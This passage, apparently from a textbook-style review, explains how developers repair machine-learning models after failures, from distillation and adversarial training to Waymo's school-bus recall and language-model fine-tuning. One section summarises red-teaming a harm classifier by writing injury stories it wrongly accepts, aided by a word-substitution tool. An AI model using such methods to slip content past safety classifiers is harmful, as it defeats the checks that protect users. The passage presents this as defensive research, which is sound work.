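Corrective data can also contain wrong labels. Srivastava and colleagues trained a character recogniser on a small, clean dataset, then retrained it on five times as much data. To imitate careless labelling, they swapped a quarter of the labels between the digit 0 and the letter o, and between the letters i and l. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital Z also fell, from 79% to 21%, although its labels were unchanged.

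A company might use such a recogniser to catch fraudulent receipts from "Nlke", spelled with an l. Assuming that the recogniser misreads each character independently, the researchers estimated that switching to the new one, which was more accurate overall, would raise the chance of misreading the name from 55% to 86%, so the company would catch less fraud.

Checking accuracy by category would have revealed this problem, but the method does not always work. In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the labels of comedy reviews in a set of film reviews. At some levels of corruption, the new model was better on both positive and negative reviews overall but worse on comedies. Finding this would have required treating comedies as a separate group or reading through the flipped reviews. At the upper end of that range, 59.5% of the flipped reviews were of comedies, compared with 20% when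 the labels were clean.

### Keeping the new version close to the old one

Developers can reduce negative flips by penalising changes during training. Yan and colleagues call their method focal distillation. For each training example $x$ with label $y$, it minimises

$$\text{loss}\big(f_{\text{new}}(x), y\big) + \big(\alpha + \beta\, c(x)\big)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{\text{new}}(x) - s_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

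Here $s$ is the list of scores a model gives to the possible answers before it converts them to probabilities, and $c(x)$ is 1 if the old version got the example right and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, the penalty for moving away from the old scores is six times as large on examples the old version got right as on those it got wrong.

The researchers first tried this on the simplest kind of update, in which they trained the same design twice on the same ImageNet data.

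| Method | Error rate of the new version | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| More weight on examples the old version got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Distillation with equal weight on every example | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Averaging 16 models in each version | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Averaging works because the quirks of single models partly cancel out, but it takes about 16 times as much computation for every answer. Focal distillation adds no computation once the model is in use.

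Reducing new mistakes sacrifices more accuracy when the update is meant to improve the model. With twice as many training images, focal distillation reduced new mistakes from 4.0% to 2.8%, but it also lost about a quarter of the improvement in the error rate. With or without distillation, the update fixed about 2.3 old mistakes, or slightly fewer, for each new one. In this experiment, then, the method mostly made the update smaller, so that it both broke and repaired fewer cases.

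Other methods involve a similar trade-off. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) sets the parameters between their old and new values. *MUSCLE* trains a small add-on to the updated language model. The add-on reduced flips while mostly keeping the gains, but it helped most when the two versions performed about equally well, meaning the update had brought little improvement.

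### Catastrophic forgetting

A model retrained only on its failures can start to fail on much more than a few borderline cases. In catastrophic forgetting, a model loses an earlier skill when it trains on something new, because both depend on the same parameters. The one-parameter cat flap shows how quickly this can happen.

When $w = 0.5$, the model gives an animal with ear score 2 a 73% probability of being a cat. Suppose a fox also has an ear score of 2, and the maker trains on that fox alone with the usual step of one tenth of the slope. Four steps change $w$ to 0.354, 0.220, 0.098 and then −0.012. The model now gives the fox a probability just below 50%, which fixes the reported failure. But it also gives every cat with a positive ear score a probability below 50%, so the flap stays shut for those cats.

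The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples with the new ones. If the maker trains on nine cats with an ear score of 2 for every fox, the average slope is zero when the model gives an animal with that score a 90% probability of being a cat. This lets the cats in again, but it also undoes the repair by letting in the fox, because the model measures nothing that distinguishes the two animals. A model that also measured snout length could learn to admit the cats and keep out the fox.

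Developers who no longer have the old data can use weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the earlier task. Yan and colleagues point out that such methods keep a model close to its old behaviour even where that behaviour was wrong. Neither weight consolidation nor reusing the old data guarantees much about situations missing from that data, and fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes changes a language model's behaviour far outside that task.

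### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Many surprising failures come from shortcuts, and developers often repair them by training on examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the data contain more than one shortcut. They built an image dataset for training models to tell city cars from country cars. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the images, and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched it in 95%.

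Methods designed to remove shortcuts reduced reliance on the background when given labels for each image's background, but the resulting models tended to rely more on the second object. Models trained on ordinary photographs showed the same pattern. The researchers also discovered that adding a certain kind of watermark made nearly every modern image model they tried more likely to classify an image as a carton, apparently because many ImageNet photographs of cartons have that kind of watermark.

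A small calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a model adds up three features (the car's shape, the background and the second object), each worth +1 for a city car and −1 for a country car, and gives each a weight of 1. A typical city car scores 3. Developers then rebalance the data so that the background no longer predicts the type of car, and retraining splits its weight between the other two features, giving each 1.5. A typical city car still scores 3.

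The new model fails on a half-hidden car, whose shape counts as only 0.5, on a city street with a cow. The old model gives the car a score of 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, which is right, but the new one gives it 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75, which is wrong. The repair has created a negative flip that a test of cars on unusual backgrounds would not reveal.

Li and colleagues found a way to reduce a model's reliance on several shortcuts at once. Their method trains a separate final layer for each kind of shortcut and combines the layers. But it only works for shortcuts the developers already know about, and developers repairing a model usually know about only one.

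### Searching for failures on purpose

Developers can look for failures themselves before users encounter them. In adversarial training, a search procedure looks for inputs that the current model gets wrong, and the developers train on those. For images, the standard form is

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(f(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

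For every training image $x_i$, the procedure finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most without altering any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. It then updates the model with a gradient descent step on the altered image, keeping the original label. The search runs again after each update, so the model always trains on the changes that currently raise its loss most.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), using the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and allowing only changes too small for most people to notice.

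| Training | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on attacked test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The improvement against attacks is large, but the model still failed on more than half of the attacked images. Of the 10,000 ordinary test images, it also misclassified at least 790 that the other model classified correctly. A common explanation is that some faint patterns in an image predict the label well on average, but a tiny change can reverse them. Adversarial training stops the model from relying on these patterns, so it misclassifies ordinary images that it needed them to classify correctly.

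Later updates can also undo the protection. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, in which the old version withstood attacks on a particular input and the new version does not. Comparing only the two versions' average resistance to attack will miss these flips, just as comparing only average accuracy misses ordinary ones.

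In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations, written by a language model, in which someone was injured. Contractors searched for failures by writing passages that described an injury but that the classifier accepted. The researchers added these passages to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. They also built a tool that showed contractors which words affected the classifier most and suggested replacements.

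After retraining, contractors took 44 minutes on average to find a failure without the tool, up from 20, and 26 minutes with it, up from 13. Performance on ordinary story continuations did not drop, so retraining on failures does not always cause the drop that Madry and colleagues measured.

This is good evidence that the repairs carried over to new passages, since the contractors had to find failures that the classifier had not trained on. But a contractor would still find about 11 failures in an eight-hour day without the tool and 18 with it. The search times also don't measure how often the classifier fails in use, because the contractors' passages are not a random sample of the passages it would classify. Another kind of search might find failures much faster.

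### Repairing robots and agents

Several projects from 2026 repair a system by adding a correction to a frozen model. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A recording of a robot dropping a bowl shows that it failed but not what it should have done, so *FailPatch* learns the corrections from successful demonstrations and learns when to apply them from failed runs.

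The method adds eight small correction modules and a selector, which together have 0.52% as many parameters as the whole model. A language model first marks the point where each failed run began to go wrong. In states before that point, and in clean successful runs, training rewards the selector for choosing a ninth option that leaves the original model unchanged. In later states, it rewards corrections that move the model's internal numbers towards those from similar successful moments, and penalises large changes.

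On four simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 49.5% to 60.5%. Fine-tuning the whole model on the successful demonstrations reached only 52.75%. On three tasks with real robots, success rose from 41.1% to 57.8%. But with 90 trials for each version, that 17-point gain has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Yu and colleagues tested the model with and without the patch on the same 400 simulated starting positions, but they report only total successes, which rose from 198 to 242. The patch could therefore have fixed 44 failed runs and broken none, or fixed 94 and broken 50. Removing the option to leave the model alone lowered the success rate from 60.5% to 56.5%, which suggests that needless corrections do some harm.

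*Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves an AI agent's model unchanged and repairs the harness, the software that gives the agent its information, passes on its actions and returns the results. The researchers trained a second language model to read an agent's failures and write a patch for the harness. They gave it ten failures from each of three kinds of task (online shopping, household chores in a text game and database queries), and it wrote one patch for each kind. Over three repetitions, the patches raised the success rate on 1,270 unseen tasks by an average of 8.9 percentage points.

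Two much larger language models, given the same failures and asked for a patch, made the agent worse on average, by 4.3 and 0.4 points. The difference seems to come from how the researchers trained the editor. They first trained it on 877 example patches, then used reinforcement learning, with the change in success after rerunning the whole batch of tasks as the reward. The batch included tasks that had originally succeeded, so patches that broke them received a lower reward. In the paper's main comparison, the agent succeeded in 44.3% of tasks without a patch, 46.4% with patches from an editor that had only the supervised training, and 53.6% with patches from the fully trained editor.

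Even when patches help on average, individual ones can break tasks that previously succeeded. One patch for household tasks raised the number of successes in a batch of ten from one to six, by fixing six tasks and breaking one. A patch by another language model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, reduced successes in a different batch from seven to none. It forced the agent to put down the first object it found, which made it fail tasks that required collecting two.

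Corrected steps can also serve as ordinary labels. In *GeoDisaster*, Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents that use satellite data and maps to analyse floods, damaged buildings and similar problems. They collected the agents' most common errors, such as invalid tool requests or stopping too early, and replaced each wrong step with a correct one that software could check. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected steps raised answer accuracy on held-out tasks from 22.9% to 82.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 90.1%.

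Much of the first gain may come from learning the tools and the answer format, since the comparison is with a team that had no training on these tasks. Hasan and colleagues say that the supervised stage cannot teach recovery from situations outside its data, so they add reinforcement learning. DAgger addresses the same problem by labelling the situations that a model's own actions lead to.

### When a repair carries over

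The repairs that worked on new cases fixed recurring failures with a common cause. In one batch of shopping tasks, the agent kept buying a suitable product before choosing the required colour or size. Adding a single check before each purchase raised the number of successes from two to five, including the original two. Yu and colleagues needed more examples, perhaps because robots fail in more varied ways. Average success rose from 49.25% with no failed runs in training to 53% with 10 per task, 58.5% with 30 and 60.5% with 50.

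The system must also be able to recognise the situation that needs correcting. In the robot study, a simple classifier used the model's internal numbers to separate normal moments from failing ones with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The one-parameter cat flap has no such information about foxes, so more fox photographs cannot help it. Developers can test for this before a repair by checking whether a simple classifier can separate the failures from similar successes.

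The successful patches also applied in only a few situations. The shopping check ran only when the agent tried to buy something, and the robot's corrections mostly stayed off until a run began to go wrong. Gemini's rule applied too broadly and overrode decisions the agent had been making correctly. Retraining all of a model's parameters isn't limited to particular situations, so developers who do it have more reason to test everything again. Rerunning earlier successes, as Shao and colleagues did during training, is the most direct way to catch new failures.

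Most of this evidence concerns new examples of the same tasks. Yu and colleagues also tested their patched robots in simulated scenes with unfamiliar textures, clutter and lighting, though they had collected all the failures in plain scenes. Success rose from 28% to 37.5%, nearly as large a gain as in the plain scenes.

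## A correction tested in service: Waymo and stopped school buses

Researchers usually test a repair on cases they have selected. When a company repairs cars already on public roads, other people also record the failures that remain. Waymo, two federal agencies and a school district all published accounts of the company's attempt to keep its driverless taxis from passing stopped school buses.

A US school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Under Texas law, drivers approaching a bus with these signals on must stop and stay stopped.

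### A fault that arrived with an update

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident. *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, from NewsNation, reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible.

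The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) rates the likelihood of earlier similar incidents as high. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November.

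Waymo explained the cause in a filing that NHTSA, the regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

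These incidents resemble negative flips, because Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the new release. An existing feature was acting on the output of one that had changed, so testing the new predictions alone might not have revealed the problem.

Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations were not linked to it.

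### The fix and the recall

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, the corrected software no longer prioritises keeping out of the way over staying still for a school bus with active signals. The release also included other "enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

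On 5 November Waymo wrote to the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) that software updates were in place. In its reply, Austin ISD (2025) complained that five of the 19 violations had happened after that letter, one of them while a student was still in the road. The district put the average at 1.5 violations a week. It demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

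The five violations are weak evidence against the fix. The last happened on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing it, so some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

On 24 November 2025, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. By then it had updated all of them, so the recall required no further work. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company believed the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, 2025, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*).

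### Violations after the fix

The district also had a video from 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update. According to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, it showed a Waymo car passing a stopped bus while students were boarding.

In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for further tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and the session lasted four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said "another two or three violations" followed. Such a session can help test whether the cars recognise different designs of bus, but a parking lot is a poor substitute for a busy road where other drivers are passing the bus.

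By the middle of January, the district had counted 24 violations in total, five more than it had by November. About eight weeks had passed since the end of the rollout. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, roughly eight new violations would be expected at the earlier average of 1.5 a week. At that rate, there would be five or fewer about one time in five by chance alone. The count is therefore compatible both with a fix that changed nothing and with one that halved the violations.

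### The morning of 12 January 2026

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car was driving east in Austin on East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction. On the other side of the road, a school bus had stopped for students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, reconstructed what happened from video. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives this sequence:

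1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did.
2. Three vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere advise the car: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
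6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

There was no crash. The software had stopped the car correctly, and the error came from the human agent responsible for answering its question, who answered "No". Keeping the car stopped until the bus withdrew its stop arms would have been legal. The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer, and its March 2026 report gives no probable cause.

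The agent's job was much like labelling training data. But while correct labels on similar examples can outweigh one wrong label in a large training set, one wrong answer from the agent was enough to send the car past the bus.

More labelled pictures of school buses would have helped only if they had made the software confident enough to decide without a remote agent. Waymo could also change the remote service, for example by requiring a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. This would add some delay, but the car is already stationary.

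A violation after the fix does not prove that the recalled fault survived. That fault made a car drive on because it calculated that it was blocking the bus. On 12 January, the car drove on after a person told it that there was no bus with active signals, so this violation could have happened even if Waymo had repaired the fault completely.

NHTSA had asked how the software or a remote agent decides that a car may pass a stopped school bus in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent about six weeks earlier, on 3 December. The NTSB report mentions another violation on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but does not describe its cause. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026).

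### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) reports that the query, numbered RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that this is nearly three-quarters of Waymo's own cars, and that NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation at about the time it opened the query.

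Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason for its query, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date of 17 November 2025. NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents. Austin's figures up to mid-January show the opposite pattern, with 19 violations before that date and five after it. NHTSA must therefore be counting later incidents, incidents in other places, or a different selection of cases.

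A majority of incidents after the fix shows that the behaviour continued, but not that the fix had no effect. The fault was widespread for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and nearly a year passed between the update and the query. For example, two incidents a week for nine weeks would make 18. If the fix then cut the rate by 70%, to 0.6 a week, 35 school weeks would produce another 21, so most incidents would still come after the fix.

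The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes and had halted freeway driving across the US after California barred its cars from the state's freeways. Waymo thus narrowed the operating domain while it worked on a correction, as Austin's schools had asked it to do a year earlier.

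### Waymo's defence

Waymo's best evidence is its statement, in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), that it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March 2026. If schools were open for about 20 weeks between then and the query, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of Austin's average in autumn 2025.

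This is good evidence of a real improvement if school districts kept filming and reporting violations as before. However, the clean period began about four months after the November update, so later changes to the software or to remote assistance may have caused the improvement. NHTSA and Waymo could therefore both be right, NHTSA that the original remedy was inadequate and Waymo that its cars now behave much better. Some incidents also don't lead to citations, including the first one that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September 2025.

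Waymo also cites its injury record. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the company says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians. Independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled fault.

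These figures are strong evidence that the cars are safe overall, but we can learn little from them about this particular repair. A car can pass many stopped buses before a child steps out in front of it, so injuries are too rare to show whether the behaviour has changed. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, according to the company. NHTSA (2026) is investigating that collision separately, and according to its summary the child ran out from behind a double-parked car.

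Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that Austin's buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district installed cameras and began issuing citations. Waymo's 24 violations in about half a school year would be roughly 0.7% of the total for that period.

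That could be better or worse than human driving, depending on how often Waymo's cars meet stopped buses. If they made up 2% of the vehicles that met one, they would be breaking the law about a third as often as the average vehicle, but if they made up only 0.2%, more than three times as often.

Hafezizadeh also noted that there were fewer repeat offenders. When all of a company's cars run the same software, a repeated violation suggests a problem that could recur anywhere in the fleet, but one good correction could also reach every car within days.

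### What would settle whether the fix worked

Public documents do not establish what kind of correction Waymo made. Waymo's description of the new priorities would fit a rule that keeps the car still, retraining on labelled encounters with school buses, or both. If the engineers only added a rule, the case is not evidence for or against corrective retraining, though it is still evidence about how hard it is to verify a repair to a system with learned parts.

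The most important missing figure is the number of stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered. Suppose they encountered 1,900 before the fix and illegally passed 19, or 1%. If they then encountered 2,000 and passed five, the rate fell to 0.25%, but if they encountered only 500 and passed five, it stayed at 1%. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but public accounts of the case do not include the answer.

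To judge the repair, investigators would need:

- the number of encounters with stopped school buses for each software version, including those where the car behaved correctly
- every illegal pass, whether or not it led to a citation, with bus-camera footage to check the company's records
- the cause of each pass, so that they can separate the recalled fault from missed signals and wrong answers by remote agents
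- a comparison of the old and new software on the same recorded encounters, to find out whether the fix handles the reported cases, handles similar ones and leaves earlier successes intact

The causes of the violations matter because the fault behind the recall could have disappeared even if the total number of violations barely fell. The remaining violations would then come from other kinds of failure, each rare on its own.

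Replaying recorded encounters would be quick, but the other road users in a recording can't react to what the new software does differently, just as recorded aircraft can't. Investigators would therefore also need results from the road. If the new version encountered 3,000 stopped school buses without illegally passing any, the rule of three would give them about 95% confidence that its rate of illegal passes was below one in 1,000 for similar buses and roads.

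## How far demonstrations settle what a language model does

Most requests to a language model have many acceptable answers, whereas a driver approaching a stopped school bus has only one correct thing to do. Nobody can list all the acceptable answers in advance, but developers still train these models partly by supervised learning, using written answers as the labels.

### Text as its own label

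Training starts with pretraining, a self-supervised stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In "The cat came in through the flap", for example, "flap" is the label for the words before it, and a text of 1,000 tokens provides 999 such examples. The loss is the same cross-entropy as for the cat-flap classifier, but the possible labels are tens of thousands of tokens instead of two categories.

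The labels in pretraining are text that somebody wrote, which may be false, rude or a joke. Given the question "How do I keep foxes out of my kitchen?", a pretrained model may answer it or continue with three more questions, because web pages contain both patterns. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

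### Fine-tuning on written answers

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same procedure on prompts paired with example answers. For the question about foxes, the example answer might be "Fit a flap that reads your cat's microchip." Developers join the prompt and the answer into one text and add a marker where the answer ends, so that the model also learns when to stop. Usually only the answer's tokens enter the loss. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, the loss is

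$$-\sum_{t=1}^{m} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. The model computes each probability from the earlier tokens in the demonstration. In use, the earlier tokens are the model's own, so errors can compound as they do in behaviour cloning.

OpenAI used this procedure as the first stage of training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked the model's outputs, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning used those predictions as rewards. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter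 InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

A later paper, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. These contained about 750,000 tokens, while pretraining had used 1.4 trillion, nearly two million times as many. People judged the model's answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons on 300 test prompts. The researchers explain this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use.

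This would explain why so few examples have such a large effect. All 1,000 answers share a helpful tone and a similar layout, so every training step pushes the parameters in much the same direction, whereas a given fact may appear only once.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that fine-tuning can do more than change style. It compared a copy of an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples with copies fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school mathematics. The single-task copies did much better on the tasks they were trained for.

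The LIMA training set included 13 examples of refusing a harmful request. After training, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. The examples were enough to teach the model to refuse some harmful requests that were not in its training data, but they did not determine which ones it would refuse.

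Developers still combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The demonstrations now often come from another model, a practice called distillation. The rewards can come from software that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs a program's tests.

### Scoring answers that have no single label

Unlike a classifier's answer, which either matches the label or doesn't, a written answer can differ from the demonstration in every word and still be better. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after one pass through the training data, while people's ratings of the answers kept improving with further passes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues also found that this loss was no guide to quality, so they chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

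Suppose a question has ten equally good wordings. A model that gives each a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 whichever one the demonstrator wrote. A second model gives one wording 99% and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the other nine. Its loss is 6.8 if the demonstrator wrote one of those nine, although its answer is just as useful.

Developers therefore ask people, or another model, which of two answers is better. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, the rate expected if each independently picked the better answer 84% of the time. The statistical guarantee for a frozen model still applies to such preferences, but it covers how often similar labellers would prefer the model's answers on similar prompts, not how often those answers are true.

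The answers also vary between runs. A frozen language model computes a fixed list of probabilities for the next token, but the software usually picks the token at random according to those probabilities. LIMA used a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and dropped the least likely tokens once the rest added up to at least 90%. If three tokens start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these settings leave two tokens with 73% and 27%. With five such independent choices, two runs would give the same answer only about 8% of the time. Always taking the most likely token removes this randomness.

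Small changes to the prompt also cause variation. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) uses a measure called reliable@10, which counts an instruction as followed only if the model succeeds on all ten prompts in a group of close variants. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% on the ordinary measure to 88% on reliable@10, and the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%. If each variant had failed independently at the ordinary rate, the scores would have been about 66% and 16%. The failures therefore cluster on certain instructions, so a user could learn to avoid some of the failures.

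### More answers, with errors in unexpected places

People often judge what a tool can do by what they find hard themselves. Someone who has watched a model add two 50-digit numbers will trust it with 3,913 + 92. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether such trust is safe. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families sums, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and text-editing tasks, each with 15 wordings of the request. They rated difficulty from 0 to 100 based on volunteers' expectations of failure.

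The researchers sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant (refusals and text that doesn't answer the question). Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were correct more often and less sensitive to wording. But they avoided far fewer questions, and many of the additional answers were wrong. For example, a model might answer 30% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly before fine-tuning, and 50% correctly and 45% wrongly afterwards. It would be more capable, but the share of its answers that are right would fall from 60% to 53%.

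The models made more errors on questions that people find harder, so difficulty was a useful guide on average. But it predicted the fine-tuned models' successes less well than the raw models', and newer models improved mainly on difficult questions. No LLaMA model answered 60% of even the easiest group of questions correctly in any of the five areas. Volunteers who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, except on easy sums and many anagrams.

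Some of the fine-tuned models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, but the researchers report the same pattern in the six fine-tuned BLOOM models, which had not. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone can cause it. The raw models' avoidant responses were often irrelevant text, so the loss of avoidance is only partly a loss of caution. It still matters to users, because they can spot irrelevant text more easily than a plausible wrong answer.

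The study did not cover reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give anecdotes about newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which unscrambled "electroluminescence" but not "yummy". *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested the problem more systematically and found that reasoning models could solve well-known puzzles but tended to fail on versions the researchers had made trivial. The models' mistakes suggested that they had memorised the originals.

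*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared how well people and small models understood deliberately confusing computer code. The accuracy of four reasoning models correlated with people's accuracy (0.30 to 0.47), but the accuracy of models tuned for instructions or coding hardly did. Training in reasoning may bring a model's failures somewhat closer to what people expect, although even a correlation of 0.47 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

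*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger mismatch in visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 problems. The models also tended to solve different problems, so one model's successes did little to predict another's. But the researchers designed the exam to test a particular weakness, so its results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet such failures.

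Asking a model how hard a task is doesn't help much either in predicting whether it will succeed. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study based on a graduate economics exam, models could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings were otherwise barely related to whether they succeeded. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and accuracy fell most on problems the models had rated easy.

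### Forecasting success on a single task

A separate predictor can do better. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use a language model with written scoring guides to rate each question's demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and how unusual the question is. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is below the level the question requires.

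To make forecasts, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the ratings and a measure of how easy each question is to guess. The labels were each model's past successes and failures on 16,108 questions. They scored the forecasts with the ranking measure from the pneumonia study, on which someone who knew only the model's average score would get 0.5.

| Questions being forecast | Average over 15 models | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 |
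|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

This is progress towards knowing which cases will fail. But the classifier is itself a supervised model, and it gets worse when the source changes, especially for reasoning models such as o1. Microsoft's web page on the method, *ADeLe*, gives its accuracy as about 88% for models like GPT-4o. That figure appears to be the ranking measure in the table rather than the share of forecasts that turn out right.

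### Why predicting text leads to false statements

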